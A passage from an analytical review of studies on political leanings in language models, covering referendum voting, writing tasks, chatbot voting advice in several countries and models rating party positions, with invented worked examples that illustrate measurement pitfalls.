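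All the models voted on the same 48 proposals, which differed from the Smartvote questions. If the 48 happened to include several left-wing proposals that the models opposed, every model would move away from the left at the same time. Testing more proposals, or using the same policies in the questionnaire and the votes, would reveal this problem, but adding more models would not.

The answer format changed too, from Smartvote's four options to yes or no. Barmettler scored agreement on Smartvote by the squared difference between the model's answer a and the party's answer b, both coded from 0 to 100:

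A = 100 × (1 − mean of (a − b)² / 100²)

He argues that switching to yes or no can lower agreement but cannot reverse the order of the parties. An invented example shows that it can:

| Question | Model | Left party | Centre party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 (rather yes) | 25 (rather no) | 100 (yes) |
| 2 | 75 (rather yes) | 25 (rather no) | 100 (yes) |
| 3 | 100 (yes) | 100 (yes) | 0 (no) |
| Agreement on the four-point scale | | 83% | 63% |
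| Agreement on yes or no alone | | 33% | 67% |

The model's answers differ from the left party's twice, but only slightly. When every answer is reduced to yes or no, small differences count as much as large ones. Reducing the real Smartvote answers to yes or no and recalculating the gradient would show how much of the reversal comes from the format.

The models may also have memorized the results. GPT-5.4's votes matched the outcome of 47 of the 48 referendums. Barmettler accepts that memorization could explain this, but argues that it could not explain the new gradient, because memorizing a result does not determine which party a model matches. However, a model that repeated the results would agree with each party exactly as often as the electorate did, so it could look centrist merely because Die Mitte is often on the winning side.

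To test whether the models had memorized results, he compared votes held before and after each model's release. Command A matched 80% of the earlier results and 75% of the later ones, and Llama 4 Maverick matched 75% and 62.5%. Neither drop was significant, but each model had only eight later votes, so a single vote changed the later figure by 12.5 points.

### Two models that almost always vote no

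Grok 4.20 voted yes on three of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on eight. Whether a proposal was progressive or conservative made little difference. Grok voted no on 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral voted no on 78% and 88%. Barmettler interprets the no votes as an aversion to change, since a no vote in a Swiss referendum keeps the law as it is.

Status quo bias is a preference for current conditions regardless of their merits. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) describes a founding experiment in which Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a pronounced status quo bias among 486 students making decisions about budgets, investments and jobs.

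Like the always-"for" voter in parliament, a voter who always says no can appear to have a political position. Suppose the left party recommends no on 40% of proposals, the centre party on 60% and the right party on 50%. The voter agrees with the centre party 60% of the time and with the other two less often, so the votes look centrist. Grok said no to all but three of the 48 proposals, so its agreement with a party could differ from an always-no voter's by up to about six points.

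This cannot fully explain the reversal, because the other six models voted yes on 45% to 65% of the proposals and their gradients also moved. They might still be more cautious than the Social Democrats if that party recommended yes much more often, but they were not unusually cautious compared with Swiss voters. GPT-5.4 voted yes 23 times and differed from the electorate once, so voters accepted either 22 or 24 proposals.

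Even Grok and Mistral may not have been reacting to change. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun had five models judge legal texts, a task that involved no reform. When he asked Mistral Small in German to label 755 contract clauses "valid" or "void", it called 163 void. When he asked whether it agreed that each clause was valid, it answered no 600 times. When he asked whether it disagreed, it answered yes 490 times. The model rejected the clauses far more often under both of these wordings than when it labeled them, whether rejection required a no or a yes.

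Braun interprets his English results as a bias towards the word "no". However, for the question about disagreement, he compares how often models answered "no" with how often they chose the opposite label. When the answers are compared with the matching label instead, all five models rejected the statement more often under both wordings. Mistral Large's votes in the Swiss study could come from a similar tendency to reject whatever is proposed in the prompt.

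### Changing the language or adding information

Barmettler counted how often a model gave the same answer in all four languages, ignoring refusals. The figure ranged from 50% for Mistral to 98% for GPT-5.4, with Llama at 58% and Claude at 94%. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the German summaries but 82% of the Romansh ones it answered. But it refused to answer 42% of all the Romansh summaries, and counting those refusals as no votes would reduce its Romansh yes share to about 48%.

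A model can answer consistently without responding to the content of the proposals. Grok gave the same answer in all four languages on 83% of the proposals, but it nearly always voted no, so its answers would have matched about 61% of the time even if they had been unrelated across languages. GPT-5.4 voted yes on about half the proposals, so unrelated answers would have matched only 13% of the time.

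Adding background and arguments changed few votes. Models answered consistently across the three lengths on 81% to 96% of the proposals, although Grok's share of yes votes rose from 6% to 25% with the full text. This fits poorly with Barmettler's preferred explanation, that models support progressive principles but become cautious when a concrete policy has downsides. If that were true, the longer texts should have shifted their votes more. Many Smartvote questions are concrete too, such as one proposing a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

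### Written texts before the Swedish election

To get closer to ordinary chatbot use, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues measured the positions in texts that six models wrote in Swedish before the parliamentary election of September 2026 (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). They combined each of 107 issues, 97 from three voting advice applications and 10 of their own, with each of 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and social media captions. They wrote a neutral, a positive and a negative version of every prompt, which gave 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in total.

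Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated each text from +2 (only supports the proposal) through 0 (balanced) to −2 (only opposes it). Human coders had not finished checking a sample of these ratings. A model's position on an issue is its average rating across the neutral prompts, leaving out refusals. On introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 produced 11 texts rated +2, one rated +1, 25 rated 0, 17 rated −1 and 20 rated −2:

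(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

This average suggests mild opposition because half the texts opposed the proposal, a third were balanced and the rest supported it. A user could therefore get a text on either side, depending on the kind of writing requested.

The researchers compared these averages with the parties' answers, which the voting advice applications coded as −2, −1, 1 or 2. The table gives the average distance on 97 issues for three of the models. The results for DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral were similar to Claude's.

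| Party | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT Chat Latest | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Greens | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but by small margins. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Bruinsma and colleagues found that no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says that the models don't support any party and often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics. But the headline of Karlgren's article in the news outlet Dagens PS, *Forskare*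 (2026), called chatbots "centerpartister", or supporters of the Centre Party. Only GPT was about as close to that party as to the Social Democrats.

"The middle" may partly be a product of the scoring. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every issue, so its distance from a party would depend only on how strong the party's answers were. It would look closest to whichever party most often chose "agree" or "disagree" over the stronger options. A model can also look closer to a party on the other side of an issue. For example, a model that scores 0.3 is 1.3 points from a party at −1 and 1.7 from a party at 2, although it leans the same way as the second party. These scoring effects matter most for GPT, which wrote mainly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues.

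The prompts may also have encouraged support. On neutral prompts, no model wrote mainly opposing texts about any issue. But the researchers' examples of neutral prompts include a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is already a request for a supportive text. The models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals are politically opposed. When explicitly asked to argue against a proposal, every model complied at least 97% of the time.

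Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, it scored 1.22, while the others averaged −0.03. On life sentences for teenagers, it scored 1.07 and the others averaged 0.36. Grok wrote one-sided supportive texts more often than any other model, which could explain some of these gaps but not the results on gender. It was less supportive than the others of a third legal gender (−0.46) but much more supportive of repealing the existing law (1.92).

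### One disposition, several, or a preference for current law

These results could come from a single political disposition that each instrument measures with error. The correlation between two instruments then depends on how much the models really differ:

r = V_true / (V_true + V_error)

V_true is the variance of the models' real positions, and V_error is the variance of the random error, assumed to be the same for both instruments. If V_true is 1 and V_error is 3, the correlation is 0.25, even though both instruments measure the same thing. The Smartvote models were so close together that this could easily have happened. A researcher could add models trained on different parties' speeches, like those of Chalkidis and Brandl. If this raised V_true to 9 and V_error stayed at 3, the correlation would rise to 0.75. That increase would be evidence for a single disposition, and a correlation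 that stayed near zero would be evidence against it.

Random error would not move all eight models in the same direction, so this explanation also needs a constant distortion from the format or the choice of proposals. Evidence suggests that format can have large effects. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that merely relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that wording, language, answer format and elicitation method could all move the political coordinates of eight models. If the gap between instruments disappears when researchers average over many formats and use the same policies, distortion is the better explanation.

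A model may also have different dispositions for different tasks, such as answering a questionnaire, voting and writing a speech. Its positions should then be stable within each task but differ between tasks, even on the same policy. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, gave models policy choices that people in Chile, France and Brazil had already made. The political structure of the models' answers depended heavily on how the researchers elicited the choices. This is consistent with task-specific dispositions, but the format could also have distorted the answers.

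A preference for current law makes a different prediction, because it depends on what the law already is. A researcher could describe invented countries with and without a minimum wage, then ask about the policy in four ways:

| Question | Left-leaning voter | Prefers current law | Always says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum wage exists. Introduce one? | Yes | No | No |
| A minimum wage exists. Abolish it? | No | No | No |
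| A minimum wage exists. Keep it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| No minimum wage exists. Continue without one? | No | Yes | No |

Like the first two questions, the Swiss ballots cannot show whether a model prefers current law or habitually says no. Adding the last two questions would distinguish between these explanations.

Both the Swiss and the Swedish studies tested Mistral Large 2512. It voted no on 83% of the Swiss proposals, but on 31 of the 107 Swedish issues most of its texts gave only supporting arguments. These results are hard to reconcile with a general aversion to change. The model may tend to respond differently to voting and writing tasks, or the ballot format may have encouraged rejection and the writing prompts support. The proposals and languages also differed, so a fair comparison would need to use the same policies in the same language for the questionnaire, ballot and writing tasks.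 The match between the model's answers and votes could then be compared with the 85% match among Swiss MPs.

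## Which party a chatbot recommends to a voter

Voters who ask a chatbot for advice usually want the party closest to their own views. A model whose questionnaire answers lean left could still identify the conservative party that best fits a voter's views, and a model with centrist answers could fail to. Most people do not plan to ask a chatbot, but in a survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

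To test the advice, a researcher writes a voter profile, which is a set of policy views with a known closest party. The researcher gives the profile to a chatbot, asks which party to vote for, and checks the answer against the closest party. Repeating this with many profiles can reveal three different problems:

- Error is the share of voters who get the wrong party.
- Skew means that the errors favour certain parties. A party's skew is its share of the recommendations minus its share of the voters.
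- Concentration means that a few parties get most of the recommendations, even though the voters' views match many parties.

### A five-party example

In an invented country, 20 voters match each of five parties best. Each row shows what a chatbot recommends to one party's voters:

| Closest party | Socialist | Green | Centre | Conservative | Nationalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
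| Green | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Conservative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Nationalist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All recommendations | 4 | 45 | 2 | 4 | 45 |

The chatbot is right for the 50 voters on the diagonal, so its error is 50%, compared with 80% for random recommendations. The Greens and the Nationalists each have a skew of +25 points. But the two left-wing parties together get 49 recommendations, and so do the two right-wing parties, so counting only left and right would show no imbalance.

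Concentration can be measured with the formula that political scientists use to count the parties in a parliament:

N = 1 / Σ p_j²

Here p_j is party j's share of the recommendations. N is 5 if all five parties get equal shares and 1 if a single party gets everything. Three chatbots with the same error can have quite different results:

| Chatbot | Socialist | Green | Centre | Conservative | Nationalist | Error | N |
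|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 4 | 45 | 2 | 4 | 45 | 50% | 2.4 |
| Errors favour the Greens | 15 | 40 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 50% | 4.0 |
| Errors cancel out | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 5.0 |

A low N is a fault only if the parties that best match the voters are more varied than the parties the chatbot recommends. If 45 voters best matched the Greens and 45 the Nationalists, a chatbot that recommended the best match to every voter would also have a low N.

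A two-party test cannot reveal this kind of concentration. If only the Greens and the Nationalists stood for election, the chatbot in the example would recommend the right party to all 40 of their voters. In a two-party country, if a chatbot gives one party 70% of its recommendations, the other must get 30%, so a single number determines both skew and concentration.

### Deciding which party is closest

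The simplest voter profiles copy a party's own answers to a voting advice questionnaire, so there is little doubt about which party is closest. Real voters agree with different parties on different issues, so researchers need a rule for deciding which party is closest overall. Atkinson and Saproza added up each party's distance from the voter on every issue, weighted by how important the issue was to the voter, and counted the party with the smallest total as the closest.

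Two reasonable rules for matching a voter to a party can pick different parties. Suppose a voter cares equally about three issues. One party is 3 points away from her on the first issue and agrees with her on the others, while a second party is 2, 1 and 1 points away. If the researcher adds the distances, the totals are 3 and 4, and the first party is closer. If the researcher squares the distances before adding them, the totals are 9 and 6, and the second party is closer. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss questionnaire Smartvote in which small choices of this kind substantially changed the recommendations. Some of a chatbot's "errors" may therefore be near ties in which another rule would pick the party the chatbot recommended.

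How often a chatbot recommends each party also depends on the mix of voters in the test. *Hidden Distances* (2026), a study of Danish voting advice, created each artificial voter by drawing a party in proportion to its 2026 vote and copying the answers of one of its candidates at random. This method gives large parties more voters, whereas a test with one profile per party weights all parties equally. A party's share of the recommendations should therefore be compared with its share of the profiles in the same test.

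### A few parties get most of the recommendations

The Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, before the October 2025 election. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the authority asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok for the three parties that best matched each of 1,500 fictitious voters. The far-right PVV came first in 30% of cases and the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). One chatbot ranked one of these two parties first more than 80% of the time.

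*AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports that four parties (BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK) almost never came first, even when a voter's views exactly matched theirs. This is better evidence of concentration than the two parties' shares alone, since many of the fictitious voters might have matched those two parties.

Danish researchers found a similar pattern with different parties. They built fictitious voters from candidates' answers to a questionnaire and asked several models to recommend a party for each voter. The University of Copenhagen reports that the models recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first, all right-wing parties.

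In Japan, Miyazaki and Hall tested how individual details about a voter changed the recommendation. Each of their 36,300 profiles gave a gender, a region, an urban or rural home and at most one policy view, which the voter described as the most important. Five model set-ups with web search had to choose one of the eleven parties.

Miyazaki and Hall found that policy views affected recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 7 points for demographic details. Support for amending the constitution raised the share of recommendations for the governing Liberal Democrats by 50 to 68 points. Opposition to it raised the Communist Party's share by 37 to 98 points, depending on the model. Wanting to abolish the consumption tax on food had a much smaller effect, raising the Communists' share by 6 points at most.

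A voter profile with only one policy view often matches several parties equally well. On every issue where the Communists took a left-wing position, at least one other party gave the same answer, usually the Social Democrats and often Reiwa Shinsengumi. Recommending the Communists to a voter who opposes the amendment is therefore not an error, but recommending them nearly every time concentrates the recommendations on one of several equally close parties. Grok 4.1 Fast, when searching both the web and X, recommended the Communists to about 98% of these voters.

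Some recommendations on relations with China look like errors. The Communists told a newspaper that they neither supported nor opposed closer ties, while the Social Democrats were among the parties most clearly in favour. Yet when voters wanted cooperation with China, the Communists' share of recommendations rose by 60 percentage points with GPT-5 Mini and 42 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### The right side, but the wrong party

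Atkinson and Saproza used real voters' views instead of invented ones. In a survey after the 2025 German election, 6,022 voters had given their positions on taxes and spending, immigration and climate policy, and rated the importance of each issue. Gemini 3 Flash recommended a party to each voter, and the researchers compared that recommendation with the party closest to the voter's views according to CHES.

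The two matched for just under 70% of voters. Most of the other recommendations were for a party on the same side of politics, but the errors did not cancel out:

| Party | Closest by expert ratings | Recommended by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| AfD | 19% | 29% |
| Die Linke | 5% | 2% |

Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to voters who were closest to the CDU/CSU or the FDP. The Social Democrats gained most of the voters that Die Linke lost. Counting only whether recommendations went to left or right parties would have hidden much of this skew.

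The advice could still help some voters. The party Gemini recommended was closer to the voter's views than the one they had voted for in just over half of cases, and further away in about 12%. The gain was larger for people with little interest in politics or little formal education. However, the comparison covers only three issues, and people also choose parties for other reasons, such as trust in a party's leaders.

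Two features of the design could have affected the recommendations. Gemini received the voters in files of 20, so one voter's answers could have influenced the advice to another. Atkinson and Saproza say that Gemini saw only policy views and priorities, but their description of the files includes a column for each person's actual vote. If the files did include it, Gemini may have copied some recommendations from it. Copying would not explain the AfD result, because fewer than 15% of these people had voted for the party.

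In Hungary, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, known as Liberties, tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in March 2026. It took the answers of five parties from Voksmonitor, a voting advice application, and turned each party's answers into a profile. Each chatbot received every profile ten times with a request for voting advice and ten times with a request for match percentages, which gave 200 answers in total. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) gives the results for the governing party, Fidesz, and its main rival, Tisza. These are the answers to requests for voting advice:

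| | ChatGPT, Tisza profile | ChatGPT, Fidesz profile | Gemini, Tisza profile | Gemini, Fidesz profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the matching party | 0% | 50% | 10% | 100% |
| Mentioned Tisza | 20% | 10% | 70% | 50% |
| Included parties that were not standing | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |

Each column has ten answers, so 10% is a single answer. The gap between the two profiles is too large to be random variation between runs. But every Tisza answer used the same set of views, so a differently worded profile might have done better.

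For half of the requests using the Tisza profile, ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition, a small party with little chance of entering parliament, as a closest match. When asked for percentages, it never gave a score to Tisza, which went on to win a two-thirds majority. Its scores also varied between identical requests. It matched the Fidesz profile to the Socialists at 25–35% in one answer and 60–70% in another. Simon reports in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that both chatbots often picked the wrong party in the full study of five profiles.

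### When chatbots decline

In Spain, most chatbots rarely recommended a party. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) describes a test by the Open University of Catalonia and Science4Insights before the election of 29 November. The researchers asked six AI assistants 61 questions, such as which party handles immigration best, in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque.

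Of the 1,464 answers, 10.2% directly recommended a party, and another 7.7% suggested parties for different priorities. Grok directly recommended a party 40.6% of the time. ChatGPT did so 14.3% of the time, down from more than 43% in January, and Claude and Gemini did so less than 1% of the time.

The Socialists got 23.6% of the recommendations, followed by the left-wing Sumar with 16.1% and the conservative People's Party with 15.7%. Each assistant answered 244 questions, but about 99 of the 149 answers that recommended a party came from Grok and about 35 from ChatGPT. The overall shares therefore mostly reflect Grok's answers. Grok named the Socialists and the People's Party about equally often, while nearly half of ChatGPT's recommendations were for the Socialists. The questions did not describe a voter, so the test cannot show whether any of these recommendations were errors.

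Spanish voters who describe their views might get a recommendation more often than those who don't. In the Japanese study, GPT-5 Mini refused 55% of requests that contained no policy view, but 16% of those with a left-wing view and 21% of those with a right-wing one. In a later test without web search, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to recommend a party for all four profiles that lacked a policy view and for none of the 96 that had one.

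Refusals can also skew recommendations. GPT-5 Mini refused 38% of voters who opposed admitting more foreign workers, so parties that shared this position had fewer chances to be recommended. Liberties found that both chatbots sometimes said they could not choose for the user, then pointed to particular parties anyway.

### Why some parties get more recommendations

In all five countries where researchers used voter profiles, some parties got far fewer recommendations than their policies would justify. The parties that gained had little in common:

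| Country | Parties that gained | Parties that lost |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | PVV, GroenLinks-PvdA | CDA, BBB, SGP, DENK |
| Japan, left-wing views | Communists | Social Democrats, Reiwa |
| Denmark | Red–Green Alliance, Moderates, Liberal Alliance | Conservatives, Venstre, Denmark Democrats |
| Hungary | Democratic Coalition | Tisza |
| Germany | AfD | Die Linke |

The models' own political preferences alone explain these results poorly. The Danish models' own answers were close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, but neither was among the three parties they recommended most disproportionately. Models agreed least with the AfD in earlier German tests, but it was the party that Gemini recommended too often. When Japanese profiles contained no policy view, three of the five set-ups recommended the Liberal Democrats 41% to 50% of the time, and four of the five recommended the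 Communists less than 2% of the time. A political preference could still affect individual models, such as ChatGPT in Spain.

Party size doesn't explain the recommendations any better. Japan's Communists hold about 0.9% of lower-house seats, according to *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, an article in Hall's newsletter, Free Systems. In Denmark, some models never put Venstre first, although it was the second-largest party at the 2022 election. The Dutch VVD won only one seat fewer than GroenLinks-PvdA in 2023, yet the chatbots recommended it much less often. Party size is a better explanation for the German result. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data than Die Linke because it has received so much coverage.

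Poor knowledge of new parties is the most plausible explanation for the Hungarian results. Tisza rose to prominence only in 2024, and the chatbots kept including parties that were no longer standing for election, which suggests outdated information. But newness cannot explain the Danish results, because the Moderates and the Denmark Democrats both first stood for parliament in 2022, yet the models recommended one too often and the other too rarely.

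Miyazaki and Hall attribute the Japanese result to web sources. The Communist Party's website is fully open and includes a daily newspaper, while major news organisations restrict AI companies' access. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were the most common type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers.

However, the preference for the Communists did not depend on web search. When the researchers turned search off, the effect of left-wing views on the Communists' share weakened substantially for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for GPT-4o Mini or Grok 4.1 Fast. Newer models also changed little:

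| Model | Rise in the Communists' share, with search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 points | 60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 points | 42 points |

Each rise is measured against only four profiles without a policy view, so the exact figures are uncertain. Web pages could still have caused the rises if the models learned from them during training. In that case, blocking the party's site when the question is asked would make little difference.

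The chatbot might also use a different matching rule from the researcher's. Some political scientists argue that voters prefer a party firmly on their side of an issue to one whose position is close to theirs. Suppose the middle of an immigration scale is 6, a voter is at 8, the CDU/CSU is at 8 and the AfD is at 11. The CDU/CSU is closer, but a directional rule would pick the AfD. It multiplies the voter's distance from the middle by the party's, which gives the CDU/CSU 2 × 2 = 4 and the AfD 2 × 5 = 10. Atkinson and Saproza mention this as a possible reason for the AfD's extra recommendations. But a directional rule should also have helped Die Linke among left-wing voters, and Gemini recommended that party too rarely.

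### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Most of these studies changed the voter but not what the chatbot knew about the parties. A researcher could supply every party's position in the prompt, turn off web search, and run the same profiles twice, once with the parties' real names and once with letters in place of the names. The explanations predict different results:

| Cause of the skew | Real names, positions supplied | Letters, positions supplied |
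|---|---|---|
| Missing or slanted information | Disappears | Disappears |
| Reaction to a party's name | Remains | Disappears |
| Preference for certain policies | Remains | Remains |
| Directional matching rule | Remains | Remains |

If the skew disappears in both versions, the researcher can restore web search and block one website at a time to see which sources affect the recommendations. If the skew depends on the party's name, the researcher can swap the names of a large party and a small one with similar policies to test whether the better-known name attracts recommendations.

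To distinguish a policy preference from a directional rule, the researcher could reverse every position, so that voters and parties on the left end up equally far to the right, and vice versa. A chatbot following a directional rule would still favour the parties furthest from the middle, so each lettered party would get the same recommendations as before. A chatbot that prefers left-wing policies would shift its recommendations to the parties that are now on the left.

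## Whether a model can adjust to a country

To adjust its political answers to a country, a language model has to know where that country's parties stand and change its answers accordingly. Suppose a Danish user asks what a moderate health policy would look like. One model might describe every Danish party correctly when asked, yet still offer this user a compromise between Democrats and Republicans. Another might give Danes and Americans different answers but put the Danish centre in the wrong place.

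### Order and level

Attia and Chudziak's test of party emphasis covered ten issues, such as the environment and the military, for the four largest parties in Japan and in South Korea. It rated each issue on four levels, from "not a stated priority" if it filled less than 1% of a party's manifesto to a core priority if it filled more than 10%. The models answered in English from memory. They did much better than a fixed answer when comparing parties (58% against 22%) but worse when rating one party at a time (22% against 38%). Counting ratings one step away as correct raised the models' score to 58.8%, but the best fixed answer would then have scored 80.7%.

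These results exclude the residual category "Economic Goals". On the six issues where the parties really differed, the models named the party that most emphasized the issue 69.6% of the time.

Most of the wrong priority levels were too high. The models called an issue a moderate or core priority 72.2% of the time, compared with 33.7% in the manifesto coding. But their ratings still preserved the order of the parties. In the 36 cases where the ratings put a single party at the extreme, it was the right party 52.8% of the time. Direct comparisons in the same cases were right 60.0% of the time, but the difference was not significant.

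Attia and Chudziak suggest that models learn the parties' order because people write about it. Articles often describe one party as keener on welfare than another, but rarely mention that welfare fills 7% of its manifesto. When the prompt stated all four parties' correct levels, accuracy rose to 95.6%. This confirms that the models could use the answer format, although they only had to copy the answer.

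The answer labels could also explain some of the errors. The models chose from phrases such as "a core priority" without seeing the percentages these stood for. An expert on Japan might reasonably call an issue that fills 4% of a manifesto "a core priority", and would then make the same upward errors as the models. In that case, the errors would come from how the models interpreted the labels, not from a lack of knowledge.

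Models also differed in how often they answered "don't know". Claude Sonnet did so for 39 of its 72 ratings, which counted as errors. It was right on 15 of the other 33, or 45%. Excluding "don't know" answers for every model raises overall accuracy only to 26%.

The test measures how much a party emphasizes an issue, not what position it takes, so a model could get every answer right without knowing whether a party wants a larger or smaller army.

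### Models as coders of party positions

Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping (A)Ideology*, tested knowledge of stance by asking GPT-3.5 which of two European parties was more right-wing. The prompt gave only the parties' names and countries. They repeated this for every possible pair at each European election from 1979 to 2019, then turned the answers into positions with a Bradley-Terry model:

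P(i is judged to be right of j) = 1 / (1 + e^(x_j − x_i))

Here x_i and x_j are the two parties' positions. If they are equal, the probability is 0.5, and if party i is two units further right, it is 0.88. The researchers kept only the most common of seven answers for each pair. The estimated distances therefore depend on inconsistencies, such as when party A "beats" B and B beats C, but C beats A. A perfectly consistent ranking would show the parties' order but not how far apart they were.

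The resulting positions were closest to expert ratings, with a correlation of 0.78 in 2009, and furthest from manifesto coding. They were no better than existing measures at tracking how a party changed over time. Di Leo and colleagues think the model captures a party's reputation more than its policies. Newer models, including GPT-4o, did better than GPT-3.5.

The pairs included parties from different countries, so GPT-3.5 compared Danish parties directly with Portuguese ones, which Chapel Hill experts never do. Such comparisons could link the national scales. But if the model ranks two parties equally because each is known at home as "centre-left", it has only copied those scales. A high correlation with uncorrected expert ratings would not reveal this, since those ratings could have the same fault.

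Models do better when the prompt includes the party's manifesto. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2026) used models to estimate parties' positions this way. Each model summarised what the manifesto said about an issue, then scored the summary on a seven-point scale with a description for each point, according to *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs* (Benoit and Laver). The average scores correlated with expert ratings at about 0.90 on five of six issues. The descriptions give each point a fixed meaning, which the Japanese and South Korean test lacked.

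Emphasis was harder to measure, even when the model had the text. Benoit and Laver gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 246 manifestos from 21 countries and asked how important each of the six issues was. When the model had to divide a fixed total among the issues, its scores correlated with expert ratings at 0.48 on average. When it compared issues two at a time, the correlation was only 0.27. Benoit and Laver suggest that forced comparisons lose information, because an issue with a weight of 0.20 beats one with 0.19 just as decisively as 0.40 beats 0.01. Comparison is therefore not always the better method, and it seems most useful when the model lacks the facts needed to judge a level.

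They also advise against asking models to answer questions about parties from memory. The answers are usually plausible, but nobody can trace them to a document and check them.

A high overall correlation can hide errors about particular parties. In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026), a model's scores for 225 Swiss MPs correlated at 0.963 with scores based on their votes. Yet the model generally placed the Greens further left than they voted, and the Social Democrats further right. Other errors affect the whole scale. Attia and Chudziak cite a 2025 study by Caliskan and colleagues in which models placed radical parties closer to the centre than human coders did.

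A model's knowledge may also be uneven across parties and countries. When Chalkidis and Brandl asked Llama 2 to predict European parties' answers, its predictions were most accurate for green and left-wing parties and least accurate for those in the centre-right and far-right groups. A model that gave its own left-leaning answers for every party would produce much the same pattern. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, asked six models to write the official justifications for 15 Romanian bills. The models did well on routine bills, such as those putting European directives into national law, but invented plausible reasons for more politically unusual ones.

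### Using a model to judge slant abroad

Researchers often use one model to rate the political slant of another's answers. The Princeton study of ChatGPT did this on a scale from Democratic to Republican. In other countries, the judge may know the order of the parties but not their levels, and this can lead to the wrong party. Suppose a judge halves every distance from the middle of a scale from 0 to 10:

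| | Party A | Party B | Party C | Party D | Chatbot's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Judge's rating | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 3 |

The text matches party A exactly. But if the researcher compares the judge's rating of the text with experts' ratings of the parties, the text appears to be two points from A and only one from B, so a radical text looks moderate.

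The researcher can avoid this error by having the judge also rate the parties' own texts, with the names removed so that reputations have less influence. The chatbot's text and party A's text then both get a 3. Alternatively, the judge could place the chatbot's text to the left or right of each party's text. This shows where the text falls in the order of parties, but not how far it is from each one.

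Judges of even-handedness also seem to agree more on how topics rank than on overall scores. In *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), three models graded the same pairs of texts arguing for and against various policies. The share they rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, but all three found the same topics the most lopsided. No human graded these pairs, so the agreement could partly reflect a shared error.

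### Movement is not adjustment

Whether a model's answers change between countries is easier to test than whether they change in the right direction. Take each country's centre to be its median party on a common scale. If c_k is the centre of country k and m_k is the model's position when answering for that country, the slope is:

b = Σ (c_k − c̄)(m_k − m̄) / Σ (c_k − c̄)²

A slope of 1 means that the model moves point for point with the national centre, and 0 means that its movements are unrelated to it. Three invented models show why the amount of movement is not enough:

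| | Centre | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Country Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Country Z | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Average distance from the model's own mean | | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Slope | | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Models 1 and 2 move equally far, but Model 2 moves in the wrong direction. A slope of 1 also allows a constant gap, so a model could move with every national centre while always staying two points to its left.

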